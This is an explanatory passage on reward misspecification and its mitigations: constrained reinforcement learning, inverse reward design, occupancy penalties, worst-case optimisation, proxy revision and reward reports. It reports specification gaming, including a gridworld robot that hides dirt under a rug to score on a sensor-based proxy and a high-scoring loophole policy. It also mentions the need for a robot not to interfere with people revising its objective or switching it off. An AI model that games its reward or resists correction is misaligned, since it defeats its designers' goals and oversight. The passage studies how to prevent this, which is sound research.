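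The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its rating, and α, β and γ describe the person's habits. Suppose α and γ are 1 and β is 0. If one run is 3 points better on both speed and safety, the model predicts that people will prefer it 84% of the time. If it is 3 points better on speed but 3 points worse on safety, the model predicts that people will answer "incomparable" 94% of the time. A model that added the two scores would treat the second pair as a tie, just as it would two identical runs.

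This makes the learning problem harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that handles the extreme cases sensibly can make the fitting problem convex, so a search for the best-fitting scores may stop at a poor answer. The designers must also specify the number of goals, which Drago and colleagues say only requires knowing what criteria to evaluate. The delivery robot's designers would have asked for two scores, speed and safety, and none for pavement access.

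### Setting limits

Some goals are easier to state as limits. For example, a city might allow delivery robots on condition that they force aside no more than one pedestrian in every 20 trips. Engineers write such a task as a constrained problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected cost (here, the number of pedestrians forced aside per trip) and d is the limit. A standard way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price, λ, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

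L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the policy with the highest L at the current value of the weight λ. The algorithm raises λ when the policy violates the limit and lowers it when the policy is within the limit, so the designers choose the limit and don't have to set λ themselves.

In the earlier example with a limit of 0.05, λ settles around 90, the value at which the cautious and brisk policies are equally good. λ also measures how many points a tighter limit loses. Lowering the limit by 0.01 would lose another 0.9 points per trip, which is worth 54 seconds to the owner.

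*Correlated Proxies* argues that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. For example, the robot's owner counted each pedestrian forced aside as a loss of 20 points, but a limit of 0.05 implies a penalty of 90, and whoever chose the limit may not have realised this. Still, a limit is useful when a law or a medical guideline already supplies the number. It also keeps its meaning after a hardware upgrade, when a fixed weight may start to favour a different goal.

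In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a penalty derived from this method. A simulated robot moved around a 25-cell grid with four patches of dirt, which it could carry to a bin or hide under a rug. The proxy reward counted the cells where a sensor detected no dirt, while the true reward counted deliveries to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy scored 23 out of a possible 24 on it but delivered nothing.

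Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended a run still carrying some. The new agent had the same sensor score, covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. In this grid, the robot can make a patch stop looking dirty only by delivering it, covering it or picking it up and keeping it. Over a whole run, therefore:

gain in the sensor's count = deliveries + penalised events

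If designers capped the penalised events at K per run, deliveries could fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. The experiment used a weight fixed in advance, λ = 2, and didn't test such a cap.

The equation also shows a weakness in the method. A designer who can count the penalised events can subtract them from the sensor's gain to get the true reward exactly. The method therefore works here because the designer already knows what the proxy leaves out.

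The penalty may not explain all of the improvement either. The new agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's. Osei says the new agent stopped abandoning dirt, but the paper's figures include one penalised event and no covering, so the robot must have ended the run still carrying a patch. All training used a single layout.

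A limit can correct a bad weight or close a known loophole, but it would not help people in wheelchairs until somebody thought to measure blocked pavements.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive into lava.

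The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × G)

G is the true return of the behaviour the written reward produces in training, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the written one. Alice's maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, and her written reward is equally good evidence for either being the true reward.

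The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the robot can take either a four-step route with two lava cells or an eight-step detour. If entering a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, the short route averages −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. But in the worst case, the short route scores −24 and the detour still scores −8. The researchers therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards.

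"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it avoided lava reliably. In harder tests, it had no lava indicator, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. It still avoided lava when the reward written by Alice, the designer, depended directly on the readings. It did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the readings, so the robot had to both find a weighted sum that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

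The same caution makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The paper suggests that the robot eventually ask the designer about them. The method also requires a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. The experiments considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the readings, and the paper warns that such sums might fail if the readings were the colours of the terrain.

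Just as important is the assumption that the stated reward produces the intended behaviour in training. In Pan and colleagues' highway merge, the cars stopped on the slip road in the simulator where they were trained. A robot using inverse reward design would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designers wanted. The method is therefore better suited to new situations than to rewards that already fail in training. For example, if the delivery robot had never encountered a wheelchair in training, it might keep away from one because the wheelchair was unfamiliar, even though nobody had specified that goal.

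Designers may also have conflicting evidence about what a user wants. In the flight example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually booked cheap ones. The reward learned from her statement makes an hour nine times as important as a dollar, and the reward learned from her bookings does the reverse. If the program treats both sources as fully reliable and multiplies their probabilities, every possible reward looks very unlikely, and the result may be meaningless.

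Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose keeping a wide range of rewards in such cases, including trade-offs between the two extremes. All four flights then remain possible, and the program has a reason to ask Alice before booking. This addresses misweighting even when the bad weights already cause trouble in training, a case inverse reward design doesn't handle. But a program that considers too many rewards will rarely act without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their method only in a toy environment, where it balanced caution and usefulness fairly well.

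### Penalising unusual behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* takes a different approach, which doesn't require a list of possible true rewards. It penalises the agent for behaving differently from a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The comparison uses each policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of its discounted time that it spends on each combination of state and action. Training then maximises

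proxy return − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) is the sum of (agent's share)²/(base policy's share) over all combinations, minus 1. It grows quickly when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does. For example, if the base policy speeds on 1% of its steps and the agent on 10%, √χ² is about 0.90. If the base policy takes the canal path half of the time and the agent 59% of the time, √χ² is only 0.18, although the share has risen by the same 9 percentage points.

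The paper proves a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

In the earlier loophole example, for instance, where r is about 0.78, good steps make up nearly half of the base policy's behaviour. The loophole, which earns twice as much proxy reward but does great harm, makes up only a thousandth.

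| | Always take good steps | Always use the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| χ² | 1 | 999 |
| Penalty | 0.63 | 19.9 |
| Proxy gain minus penalty | 0.36 | −16.9 |

The penalty makes good steps score higher than the loophole, which would otherwise score well above them. The positive result in the last row guarantees that these steps improve on the base policy.

The guarantee depends on the correlation r, which designers can't calculate without the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty, and a perfect one requires none. Designers could ask people to rate a sample of the base policy's steps, but a sample of 200 would miss the loophole about 82% of the time. When it did, the estimated correlation would be perfect, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

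The theorem also covers only policies that stick to actions the base policy takes at least occasionally. And it may leave no room for improvement, because the penalty can exceed the proxy gain for every policy except the base policy.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of the two policies' actions in each state. *Correlated Proxies* argues that this can fail in longer tasks, because small changes in each action can lead to very different states, as the slightly smaller insulin doses did in the glucose simulator. The table compares the best results for each type of penalty. Higher (less negative) numbers are better.

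| Simulator | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control, but only 21% in the pandemic simulator. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by checking the true reward. All three proxies contained ontological errors, so the experiments provide less evidence about misweighting and scope errors.

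The method is much less useful when the base policy is poor, because the penalty is the same for a rare good idea as for an equally rare trick. If the base policy took good steps only once in a thousand, an agent that always took them would have a χ² of 999, the same as the agent that always used the loophole. If the base policy were modelled on a health authority that usually acted late in an epidemic, the method might therefore penalise early action as though it were a trick. This may partly explain the small improvement in the pandemic simulator, although the experiments didn't vary the quality of the base policy.

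The delivery robot's designers might use human couriers' behavior as the base policy. If couriers usually make room for wheelchairs, the penalty would discourage the robot from blocking the pavement, even though nobody had specified that goal. If the base policy came from an older robot that often blocked the pavement, the penalty would help preserve that fault.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

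In their work on robust optimisation, Liu and colleagues use the same information but ask what would happen if the true reward were as unfavourable as possible. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function that gives it the worst result, and training looks for the policy whose worst result is best. The adversary's choice follows from a formula, so the computer doesn't have to search for it. If P is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the agent maximises

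r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the loophole example, the new objective guarantees that an agent that always takes good steps earns at least 0.42 points more true reward per step than the base policy. The bound from *Correlated Proxies* guarantees only 0.28, and the real improvement is 0.51. The new objective therefore gives designers a less pessimistic estimate of the same policy's improvement, if they have the right value of r.

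Liu and colleagues report the best worst-case results for their method, but they trained it to achieve exactly that. In a fairer test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Their agents had higher average rewards and more consistent results than agents trained with the occupancy penalty. Some of the advantage may come from better estimates of how far each agent had strayed from the base policy. When the researchers gave the occupancy penalty the same additional training for its estimates, its worst-case results improved too.

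Training for the worst-case reward can reduce performance when the true reward is less adverse. A lower assumed correlation, r, makes the agent more cautious about pursuing the proxy. Liu and colleagues describe their agents as competitive on the true reward in the simulators, so this caution seems to have reduced performance only modestly there. But they warn that considering too many possible rewards can make an agent overly cautious, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose control.

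The narrower version of the method guards only against wrong weights on known features. It can show designers which weights would make a policy look worst, and so which features they should check. When the true reward included features missing from training, the general version still performed almost as well, but the narrower version did not. So guarding against a wide range of rewards can give some protection to goals nobody has listed. That protection is weakest for behaviour that the base policy never shows, because the correlation gives no information about how good or bad that behaviour is.

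### Revising the reward over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes assumes that the proxy never changes. In the same paper, they analyse what happens if a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off.

The person should include in the proxy the attributes that matter most at the moment. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on increasing it. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy with only the first two is good at first. If all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum of 20. The person should then switch the system off, because continuing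 with the same proxy would reduce utility to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a proxy objective contains the most sensitive attributes, any increase in it also raises utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. The person specifying the objective has to choose a new proxy before the world moves too far from that state.

This result requires the robot to be efficient, reducing an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. An inefficient robot might destroy nearly all the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately, so the guaranteed gain would be zero. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the proxy.

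Even under these assumptions, the guarantee may stop holding before the best outcome is reached. Suppose revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. A proxy limited to two attributes could raise two of the first three at the expense of the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated revision leads to the best outcome if the robot can also keep every omitted attribute constant. The person then names the most and least sensitive attributes each time, and the robot trades one for the other. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

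The most demanding assumption may be about the person, who has to see the whole state of the world, know which attributes matter most and put them into the proxy correctly. This is fairly easy at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the most important attributes are the easier ones to measure. At (7, 7, 1, 1), she would have to include well-being, which the paper calls extremely hard to measure. The proofs also concern an ideal designer. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some layouts, even though they could revise it as often as they liked within an hour.

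Revising the reward lets designers add a goal they had forgotten. If a wheelchair user complains that a robot blocked her way, the designers can change the reward before the next round of training. But they can only do this after the robot has blocked someone and the complaint has reached them.

### Who sets the trade-offs

All these methods leave important decisions to people, such as which flight to take, where to set a limit or whose behaviour to use as a base policy. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy. The paper objects to letting a self-driving car company work out the right reward for a city's traffic, because residents also need a chance to argue about what counts as good traffic.

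One proposal is for designers to publish a "reward report" for each system before deployment and keep it up to date. Developers already write model cards to describe trained models and datasheets to describe datasets. A reward report would describe what the system optimises and why. It would list the goals, performance measures, known ways the system could fail, the people it affects and how they can seek redress. It would also record the measures designers considered and rejected, and include a log of when and why they revised the reward.

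For the highway merge, such a report might record that the designers considered average journey time but chose average speed. A traffic authority could then ask what happens to cars that never join the highway. The report's evaluation section could include checks like those of Knox and colleagues. A change log for GPT-4o might have listed the new reward based on thumbs-up ratings and the tests that OpenAI ran before adding it.

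Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to use these reports, and courts to consult them when someone sues over harm. Companies may resist because a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or help people manipulate a ranking system. A company could also write a report that is accurate but too vague to be useful, so regulators would probably have to specify how much detail they need.

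A report can't settle a disagreement about weights. If some of the delivery robot's neighbours would accept 50 minutes of delay to spare a pedestrian and others would accept 150, publishing the designer's number only shows which group the designer sided with, but it gives the other group something specific to challenge. If the report also lists the people the robot affects, a wheelchair user might notice that the designers forgot her and tell them, ideally before the robots are deployed.
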